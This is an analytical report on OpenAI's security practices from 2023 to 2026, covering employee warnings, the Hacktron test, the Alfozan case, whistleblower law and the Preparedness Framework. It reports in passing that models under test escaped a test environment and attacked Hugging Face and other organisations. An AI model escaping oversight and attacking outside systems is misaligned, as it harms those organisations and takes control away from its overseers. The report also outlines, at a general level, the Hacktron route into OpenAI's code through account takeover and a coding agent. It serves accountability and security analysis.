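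The limits also have drawbacks. If they waste 2 per cent of each engineer's time, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, the laboratory loses the work of six engineers out of 300. It loses more if people miss ideas because they never saw a colleague's results. Staff may also get round the rules by pasting restricted material into a chat channel, which leaves a copy in a less protected place.

Limits on what employees can see hinder work every week, but they help only when somebody tries to steal something, and even then managers may never learn that a theft failed. A company racing its competitors will therefore tend to give employees broad access, sometimes even where limits would do more good than harm.

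A common compromise is to restrict access to the few most valuable projects and leave the rest open. This requires knowing which files are valuable. That is fairly easy for model weights but harder for algorithmic secrets, because a setting that seems routine to the engineer who chose it may be what a competitor is missing.

### The employees' complaints

According to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried, the employees who were worried about security before ChatGPT's release took their concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and board. Some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They argued that the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily.

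If the sources' dates are right, these complaints came before both the 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's memo. He would then have been repeating a warning some directors had already heard, which makes the official reprimand he describes seem odder.

The five people said a curious employee could look in the monorepo, which held most of OpenAI's code, and in the research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The two are more useful together because the documentation can explain the choices in the code.

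The five sources said that the monorepo was dense and complicated, and that this may have deterred some would-be attackers. A thief who copied it in 2022 would have needed skilled engineers, probably for weeks, to find the valuable parts. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now search that much material. Erik Avakian, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, told Plumb that such agents can navigate code much faster than a human attacker.

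The same permissions have therefore become more dangerous, and old copies have become easier to use. A thief could give code stolen in 2023 to an AI agent in 2026, although rivals will have rediscovered many of its secrets by now.

Coding agents add to the risk because employees connect them to the company's systems, often with the employees' own permissions. Someone who takes over an employee's account may then get both that access and a fast way to search. Avakian recommended giving each agent its own identity and the narrowest permissions its task allows, but in a monorepo even the narrowest read permission covers every folder.

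OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the monorepo lacks the critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for 2026 and describes the usual compromise between openness and secrecy. It is less useful about the past, because OpenAI did not say when it moved the work into separate repositories. OpenAI also said only "much of", so some sensitive work may still be in the monorepo. The employees and the company may agree on the facts but differ over what counts as sensitive.

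The sources are anonymous, and former staff can have grudges, but other evidence also supports the central claim. In its reply, OpenAI assumed that the monorepo exists and holds a good deal of the company's code. Outsiders had also gained access to it a few months earlier.

### The Hacktron test

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to reach the monorepo in less than 72 hours. The forum is a public site where customers ask for help, not the staff forum that the hacker reached in 2023. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that the researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. At least one of these gave access to OpenAI's code through Codex, the company's coding agent.

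The researchers used that access to open one harmless pull request, a proposed change to the code, and then stopped. Plumb reports that they did not read OpenAI's source code. So the test did not expose any secrets or alter OpenAI's software.

They could very probably have read the code, though. GitHub does not normally let people propose changes to a private repository they cannot read, and read permission covers the whole repository. The request was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of the repository's size. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and discussion threads in a single sequence, so the monorepo had collected more than a million of them.

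One employee's account was enough for this, but the test does not show how many other employees had the same access. The account may have belonged to a senior engineer with unusually wide permissions. The researchers did not try to enter the separate repositories where OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work, so the company's claim about them remains untested. They wrote that other connected services, such as Slack and email, might have been accessible, but they did not check.

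The 72 hours began with the discovery of the first flaw, after the team had already spent a few months studying leading AI companies. The team also had help from Anthropic's Claude models. Even so, three people working for under three days is a small effort compared with the several weeks allotted to a professional hacker at the second of the five levels on RAND's scale.

Hacktron's test is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have noticed a real thief. The researchers sent the company their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July, before they entered the employees' accounts that afternoon. They also contacted friends at OpenAI directly. A spy would not have alerted the company, and might have spent the time copying files.

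OpenAI closed the hole on its side about 14 hours after the first report, which was quick for a Saturday. But it had at first dismissed several flaws that independent researchers found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it acts promptly on reported problems.

In September the company paid Hacktron $6,500, but pointed out that its reward programme excluded tests of the forum, which another company, Discourse, runs. The exclusion was fair, since OpenAI cannot freely invite people to attack another company's servers. But an attacker would ignore it, and the route to OpenAI's code went through the forum.

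The flaw in the forum is weak evidence that OpenAI was careless, because rootxharsh and colleagues found the same faulty component in software at several other companies. The second weakness was a wrong setting in OpenAI's own sign-in system. Once the researchers got past both, how much they could reach depended on how widely OpenAI shared its code among employees, because an outsider with one employee's account had the same access as that employee.

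### The Alfozan case

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, had worked there since July 2025 and had his own account, so he did not need to steal one. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on 30 September 2026 in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company determined that it had been there since about 28 September.

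The allegation in the case that bears most on internal access concerns an AI tool for employees. A court filing says that, besides the documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, Alfozan used it to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he asked a "productivity tool", possibly the same one, about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders worked.

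If the filing is accurate, an engineer could look for information on the leaders' travel by asking a question in plain language. Companies normally limit such tools to documents the user has permission to open. If OpenAI did so, the weakness was in the permissions, and the tool only made the documents easier to find. If the tool could read documents that Alfozan could not, OpenAI had a vulnerability. It is unclear from public accounts of the filing which was the case. Many companies let all staff see calendars and room bookings anyway.

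The alleged bugging also suggests that OpenAI kept some things from its engineers. According to prosecutors, company leaders used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. Someone who had access to all of that in writing would have had less reason to risk hiding a recorder there. The inference is weak, though, because people say things in meetings that nobody writes down.

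No court has ruled on these charges. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia.

Prosecutors have hinted at a Saudi connection. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) describes a filing in which prosecutors said that a Saudi military official had paid for the former employee's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for paternity leave. Prosecutors have not explained what he might have wanted to do with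 the recordings.

Judge Alex Tse granted the former OpenAI engineer bail of $1 million on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was over.

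They also said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), quoting CNBC, says the files include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. Most of these are very unlikely to have come from the recorder behind the television if somebody installed it only on about 28 September. They may have come from another device or from meetings Alfozan attended. The latter would mean that an ordinary engineer heard valuable secrets in the course of his work.

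The AI tool's own records would be better evidence of what it could find for Alfozan than the verdict would be. A conviction would establish that he bugged a room or tried to, but not necessarily what the tool could find, and an acquittal would not show that the tool was well restricted.

AsiaOne reported that some former employees were not surprised by the news of the recorder. Their reaction fits the earlier complaints, but people often feel afterwards that they saw something coming. Restricting access to the monorepo also would not have stopped a hidden recorder.

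### From 2026 back to 2023

Neither the Hacktron test nor the Alfozan case could have happened in the same way in 2023. Hacktron went through a coding agent that OpenAI launched in 2025, and Alfozan joined that summer, more than a year after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The five sources' recollections are the only new evidence about the earlier years, and they describe a general practice without naming a flaw that anyone could check.

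Still, the test makes those recollections easier to believe. A repository of that size takes a long time to build up, and splitting one is slow because so many programs depend on each other. If OpenAI has only ever tightened access, an employee's account in 2023 could open at least as much as a similar account could in July 2026.

OpenAI may have loosened some access since 2023. Coding agents are more useful when they can read more code, which gives companies a new reason to widen permissions. The account that Hacktron used might therefore have had more access than its owner had three years earlier. The sources describe broad access as an old worry, which is evidence against this, but they were looking back over several years.

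Broad access was probably also less dangerous then. OpenAI had far fewer employees than in 2026, so there were fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to recruit. An intruder would have had to search the monorepo without today's AI agents. Employees who thought in 2022 that the risk was tolerable may have been right, even if the same arrangement would be reckless now.

Aschenbrenner thought that people underrated the theft of algorithmic secrets, which a thief would look for in code and research notes. The new evidence makes his general warning more plausible, though nobody can tell whether his memo mentioned the monorepo.

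The evidence from 2026 supports Saunders's claim much less, because his claim was about model weights, not code. That evidence would be much the same if the flaws he described had never existed.

The Hacktron test does not show that the 2023 hacker got beyond the staff's messages, because it involved a different forum connected to different systems.

OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing two lists from 2023, one of the accounts that could read the monorepo and one of the projects it already kept elsewhere. Neither list would reveal a training method, but the company has not published them.

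## How employees report security problems, and what they risk

An OpenAI employee who finds a security problem can take it to a manager, the executives, the board of directors, the government or the press. Those later in this list are usually better able to force a change, but approaching them puts the employee's job, pay or legal position at greater risk. The public rarely learns anything from reports made within the company.

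| Who hears the complaint | What the employee risks | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Little beyond a name for being difficult | Nothing |
| Executives | The goodwill of the people who decide on pay and dismissals | Nothing, unless someone leaks the exchange |
| Board of directors | Discipline for going over the executives' heads | Nothing, unless a director or the employee speaks later |
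| Government | Dismissal, if the law does not protect the report | Nothing from a confidential tip; a named account from a public hearing |
| Press | Dismissal, and a lawsuit for revealing secrets | The allegation, often without a name or technical details |

### Managers and executives

A manager can correct a wrongly set permission but usually cannot delay a product or slow down hundreds of researchers. Complaints that would require such a delay or slowdown have to go to the executives.

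In 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. New York Times reporters read the messages. According to their story of 29 September, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard also ran, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols. Months after their warning, models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

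OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening protections around research and testing, but needed to improve faster.

Because reporters read the emails, this warning is better documented than Aschenbrenner's memo. The headline's claim that OpenAI had "ignored" the employees is a little too strong, since the executives answered and, in effect, refused. Only the employees have said that nothing changed afterwards, but Pusateri's reply, as summarised, does not contradict them. The attack on Hugging Face does not prove that the employees were right about the remedy, because closer monitoring might have stopped the models or might only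 have alerted OpenAI sooner.

Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. Anyone who took a security complaint to senior leaders was therefore likely to be criticising decisions made by the people who would judge it. Leaders could also agree with a concern but do little about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

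Internal complaints sometimes work. The day before the Times story appeared, OpenAI announced it was postponing its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of its own researchers' safety concerns, according to 杨. By then the Hugging Face attack had made model testing controversial worldwide, which gave those researchers leverage the two earlier employees had lacked.

### The board and the anonymous hotline

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him an official warning for taking his memo to directors. The public learned of the memo only after he had lost his job, and the directors who read it have not described it.

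OpenAI has since created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024. A hotline makes it safer to complain, but the subject of a complaint can still identify its author, for example if only three people know about a flaw in the storage for model weights. It also matters who receives the reports. Senator Schatz's office sent OpenAI a letter asking it to describe its whistleblower channels and say whom they reported to. The office noted that OpenAI already required its suppliers to have such channels and a strict policy against retaliation.

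### The price of leaving

An employee who gives up on these channels can resign and speak as an outsider, but until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could make that very expensive.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, the company asked him to sign papers containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise it. In a statement that Zvi reposted, he wrote that the papers and his communications with OpenAI made clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He refused to sign, putting at risk a stake that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million.

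A non-disparagement clause is broader than a confidentiality agreement, which forbids people to reveal a company's secrets. A former engineer who had promised not to disparage OpenAI could not safely have called its security poor, even if the criticism relied only on published news stories.

The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Zvi objected in June that the company had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the old agreements. The distinction matters to a cautious person because a company can change its intentions while a contract is still in force. Kokotajlo welcomed the promised change but was troubled that OpenAI had made it only under public pressure.

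Aschenbrenner says he declined equity worth close to a million dollars, but none of it had vested yet. OpenAI was offering him equity he had not earned in return for his signature, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose equity he already owned. Zvi thought Aschenbrenner's offer was closer to how such a bargain should work. He also suspected that OpenAI had timed the dismissal to gain leverage, although there is no direct evidence of this.

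The withdrawal of the clause helped people who wanted to criticise OpenAI in general terms, but their confidentiality agreements still barred them from disclosing technical details. It is unknown how many former employees had signed and kept quiet before May 2024, or what they might have said about the 2023 breach.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter on 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, Saunders and Kokotajlo among them, and two from Google DeepMind. Six did not give their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

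- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, letting staff take concerns about risk to those bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
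- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who found in 2023 that hundreds of colleagues could copy GPT-4 would have found something dangerous, but probably not illegal. Federal trade secrets law similarly protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

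Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed with the spirit of the letter but called it a serious error. He thought it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, and that leaks from leading laboratories could be "outright dangerous". He also feared it would damage an unwritten understanding that companies let staff voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves.

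The signatories had partly anticipated Achiam's objection. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Achiam's objection is particularly strong for security flaws, because describing an unrepaired flaw publicly can help a thief. An employee can avoid this by saying that a flaw exists without explaining it. Saunders did so in the Senate three months later, and outsiders have been unable to check his claim since.

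OpenAI did not say whether it accepted the principles. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

### Reporting to the government

Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) transcribed part of the September 2024 hearing, where witnesses described uncertainty about how to report concerns. Saunders said that employees did not know which part of the government understood their concerns and had the power to act on them. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said she had to teach herself when a disclosure was whistleblowing and when it would break a confidentiality agreement. Toner added that employees should not have to guess whether a concern about AI was financial enough to fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

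California has since addressed part of this complaint with SB 53, which protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

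The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the first test because the act sets a very high threshold for catastrophe. They do not discuss the second, which may be more useful for security. It lets an employee covered by the act report that a large developer has broken its own published rules on protecting weights, without having to predict a disaster.

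SB 53 still leaves many people who might notice a security problem unprotected. It covers only certain jobs, probably not that of an ordinary product engineer who finds an openly accessible folder of model weights, and it does not protect anyone for going to the press. Other state laws may help, but most protect only reports of legal violations.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology, which both Aschenbrenner and Saunders worried about. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to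 the annual defence bill.

Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. A separate House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), could weaken California's protections, depending on which state laws it overrides.

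Even a protected employee has to show that the report led to the punishment. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections were not the reason and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell from the timing which side is right.

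SB 53 makes such cases easier to bring. If employees can show that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired him for the alleged leak alone. However, he wrote his memo more than two years before the law took effect, and a warning about espionage probably would not have met its test for catastrophic risk.

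Officials also depend on insiders because companies do not always hand over the information officials request. In a follow-up letter about the cybersecurity incidents of July 2026, Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs the office had requested. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company may have limited an independent audit. Unlike a subpoena, a lawmaker's letter cannot compel an answer. An employee who knows what the logs contain could tell investigators what to ask for.

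### Three dismissals in October 2026

METR, which audited the Hugging Face attack, is the kind of independent organisation that the 2024 letter referred to. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, a researcher; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack.

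On 9 October OpenAI wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not published the specific violations.

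Korbak, Wang and Balesni had already given their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to The Information about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's latest models. They also said colleagues were repeating a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the company had never raised with them.

Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. His reply addresses whether he should have talked to METR at all, but not what he sent or which channel he used. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI calls the policies clear. Dated copies of the policies and his messages to METR would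 show which description is more accurate.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted his superiors and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Aschenbrenner defended his brainstorming document in a similar way, and both defences have the same weakness, since an author may overlook something the company wanted to protect. Balesni's defence is stronger in one respect, because he says that board members and senior executives knew of the work and that he understood senior staff supported it.

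If Wang's account is right, her case began with a failure of access controls. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages kept appearing among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. The mail system's logs should show how many messages she opened, and the IT department should have a record of her first request. If both support her account, dismissing her for this alone would be hard to justify.

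The three cases differ enough that OpenAI could have been right about one and wrong about another. Whistleblower law also does not clearly cover them. None of the three employees has described being dismissed for reporting a danger to a government authority, and SB 53 does not protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. Politicians still treated the dismissals as a whistleblower issue. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

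Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral judges of this, but employees could be afraid even if OpenAI acted fairly, because those who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which of their own conversations with outsiders are safe.

### How secrecy shapes the evidence

After the "Right to Warn" letter, Platformer complained that the whistleblowers offered few specifics. The only specific claim it found in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The criticism was fair, though Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Some signatories also had nothing particular to reveal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had no warning to give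 and had signed to secure the right to warn.

Confidentiality agreements tend to keep former employees from giving details that others could check. A former employee can call an incident "major" or say that flaws lasted for "long periods", but a date, a system's name or the number of exposed accounts might be a company secret. Both an honest witness who obeyed such an agreement and someone who was exaggerating would probably give vague accounts, so vagueness does little to distinguish them.

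Few people speak publicly, and many of those who do have fallen out with OpenAI, because employees on good terms with it have salaries and friendships to protect. That makes bias more likely. But the risks of speaking also deter people with trivial complaints, and somebody who gives up $2 million to criticise a company probably believes the criticism, though they can still be mistaken about systems they never worked on.

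The absence of other witnesses is also hard to interpret. Suppose each person who knows of a serious flaw has a 2 per cent chance of ever describing it publicly, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one will speak is about 64 per cent. If only five know, it is about 10 per cent. Public silence is therefore weak evidence against a flaw known only to a small security team, but somewhat better evidence against one that hundreds of engineers knew about.

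OpenAI can cite confidentiality to explain its silence, often with good reason. Disclosure could help attackers, and an employer should not normally publish its staff's disciplinary records. But privacy is a weaker reason when former employees have already publicly described the accusations against them. OpenAI could ask Korbak, Wang and Balesni for permission to release its findings, with technical secrets removed, or let an independent lawyer read the file and publish a conclusion.

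Outside security researchers are freer than employees to discuss the flaws they find. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations if an attacker had already compromised their device. His submission reportedly went unanswered until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw, paid the foundation $500 and acknowledged the problem in its public release notes. Wardle could say what was wrong, when he reported it and how OpenAI responded. But outsiders mostly find flaws in products they can examine, and are much less likely to notice a wrongly set permission on an internal store of model weights.

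## What OpenAI promised on security and what it changed

Aschenbrenner and Saunders thought OpenAI's security was too weak. People can disagree about how strong it should have been, but whether the company kept its written promises is a narrower question. OpenAI made its first detailed security promise in July 2023, after that year's breach, and its strictest promises apply only to models it rates as dangerous. None of the accounts published in 2024 shows that OpenAI broke a promise, but there is stronger evidence from 2025 and 2026 that it did.

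### The promises of 2023 and 2025

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. But the commitment did not cover algorithmic secrets, and it applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the day.

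OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, set out how OpenAI would test models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area. If a model was on course to reach High in any area, OpenAI had to strengthen its security by the time the model got there, so that nobody could bypass its safeguards by stealing it. This "might require" limiting access to weights and algorithmic secrets to a short list of named people, but the specific measures were optional.

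OpenAI could develop a model rated Critical further only if safeguards lowered its risk to High. In a worked example, the company also had to protect such a model from every new attacker it would attract. OpenAI said that hardening security takes time and has to start early. Aschenbrenner made the same argument for protecting weights well before they became dangerous.

The 15 April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion as a category and made the security measures for High models compulsory. It also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but it does not describe those controls. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

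| Promise | Security for a High model | Security for a Critical model |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No ratings; for unreleased models stronger than GPT-4, access by job need, secure storage and insider-threat detection | The same |
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Protection against exfiltration, possibly with a named access list | The same, against more attackers; no further development unless safeguards reduce the risk to High |
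| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Access by job need, logging, layered defences, round-the-clock monitoring, simulated attacks, and outside audits with public summaries | A halt until OpenAI has specified controls that meet a Critical standard |

The revised list is firmer and more detailed, but it no longer mentions algorithmic secrets by name. Unlike RAND's levels, it also does not say which attackers the measures should stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the safeguards sections generally set no level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. For example, the framework says access must be "strictly limited", but OpenAI could claim to have met that rule whether ten people had access or two hundred.

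OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides, and the board can reverse that decision.

### Which promises the accounts test

The 2023 breach came before all of these promises. It would not have broken the White House commitments even if it had happened later that year, because the hacker took staff discussions rather than model weights.

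Aschenbrenner's memo and the second incident he seems to have described may date from after 21 July 2023. OpenAI had promised particular security measures, not that its defences would stop a foreign government. Aschenbrenner believed that foreign actors could steal the company's weights, but he did not tell Patel that any of these measures were missing. The second incident would be relevant to OpenAI's promises if it had exposed the weights of a model stronger than GPT-4, but he has not revealed what it exposed.

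Saunders's testimony comes closer to showing a broken promise. His time at OpenAI overlapped with the White House commitments by about seven months. If hundreds of engineers could get at the weights during those months, OpenAI was not in practice limiting access to people who needed it. But the only model Saunders named was GPT-4, which the commitments did not cover. By "most advanced systems" he may also have meant newer models still in development. Showing a breach would require dating a flaw to after 21 July 2023 and connecting it to one of those newer models.

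Even then, OpenAI could reply that it had restricted access and that the flaw was a mistake. No company can promise software without flaws. That reply would be reasonable if the flaw lasted a week but weak if it lasted six months, which is another reason the missing dates matter.

Saunders's last two months at the company also overlapped with the first Preparedness Framework, but its security clause applied only to models at or approaching the High risk level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, the clause probably did not apply to any of OpenAI's models while he worked there.

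The requirement came into force in July 2025, when OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High for biology. It required OpenAI to limit access to "systems and data" according to "job functions, need-to-know, and operational requirements". But Reuters's five sources described a monorepo in which anyone with access to the code could see sensitive projects unrelated to their work. Hacktron's researchers got into the monorepo through an employee's account a year after the requirement took effect.

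A company that followed the framework's wording literally would have divided up the code as well. OpenAI can answer that the requirement exists to protect High models, and that the monorepo contains neither their weights nor their critical details. This is a fair reading of the framework's purpose.

There is a stronger case that OpenAI broke its promise on the internal environments where it tests its models. The framework calls for regular internal and external checks of security controls, and for simulated attacks on research systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters's sources, nobody regularly reviewed the security of the test environments. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from one of them. If the sources were describing the year before the escape, OpenAI very likely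 broke its promise. The company told Reuters that its internal tools now receive regular reviews, but the report doesn't give a date when these began.

A dispute over a different safeguard shows how much depends on OpenAI's interpretation of its framework. In February 2026, safety experts said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, without the protections against misbehaviour by the model itself that the framework required. OpenAI disagreed, arguing that the requirement applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

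The framework gives some support to both sides. Its table of requirements lists the protections for large-scale internal use without any such condition, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, mentions long-range autonomy as part of the danger. The experts' reading is more natural, since a company would normally put a condition next to the requirement it applies to. The models that attacked Hugging Face five months later reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could not have used the same defence for them.

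### What changed from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI published proposals for protecting advanced AI, including chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were used. These were goals for the industry. In a post the following month, OpenAI described its own systems, in which more than one person approved access to weights. It also said its software could grant permissions for a limited time, which would help with the forgotten permissions that tend to build up in a research laboratory. OpenAI did not publish how many people still had access.

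The company also changed who oversees security. On 28 May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. In June Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined the board and the committee. Altman left the committee in September, when the board made it independent and gave it the power to delay a model's release. OpenAI announced this on 16 September, the day before Saunders testified, and said it was dividing up internal information further and adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams.

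The committee now gives an employee in Aschenbrenner's position an obvious place to take a memo and at least one reader able to judge it. It is harder to tell whether the committee has made the weights safer. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) cited the committee and listed "security and safety controls" among its safeguards, but did not measure what either had achieved.

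One change in 2025 seemed to go the other way. In *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, Zafar relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider risk team, whose job was to stop model weights and other secrets from leaking. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said it needed to adapt the team to a wider set of threats as the company grew. The report does not give the number of people who left or the number who replaced them, so OpenAI may have replaced people who had the wrong skills, which can strengthen a team, or may equally have shrunk the team. The White House commitments required an insider-threat programme, not a particular number of staff, so the dismissals alone did not break them.

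In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly tightened its internal security. The company had begun keeping some technology on offline computers, checking fingerprints at the doors of certain rooms and blocking unapproved internet connections. It had also restricted who could know about new projects. During the development of the o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office.

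Aschenbrenner had complained that nobody would accept measures like these, which take up researchers' time. The Hacktron test showed a year later that they did not apply everywhere. The new limits may have protected the most secret projects well while leaving ordinary internal information about as open as before.

The largest known effort followed the attack on Hugging Face. AsiaOne reports that Thibault Sottiaux, an executive in charge of product development, took over a programme to secure OpenAI's internal systems and in August 2026 reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. That detail comes from one anonymous source. OpenAI has since announced that 25 per cent of its product engineers took part in a security "sprint", according to EconoTimes. The two accounts probably describe the same event, but a reassignment might be permanent, unlike a sprint. Old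 permissions return if nobody keeps removing them, so it matters how many of these engineers stayed on security work.

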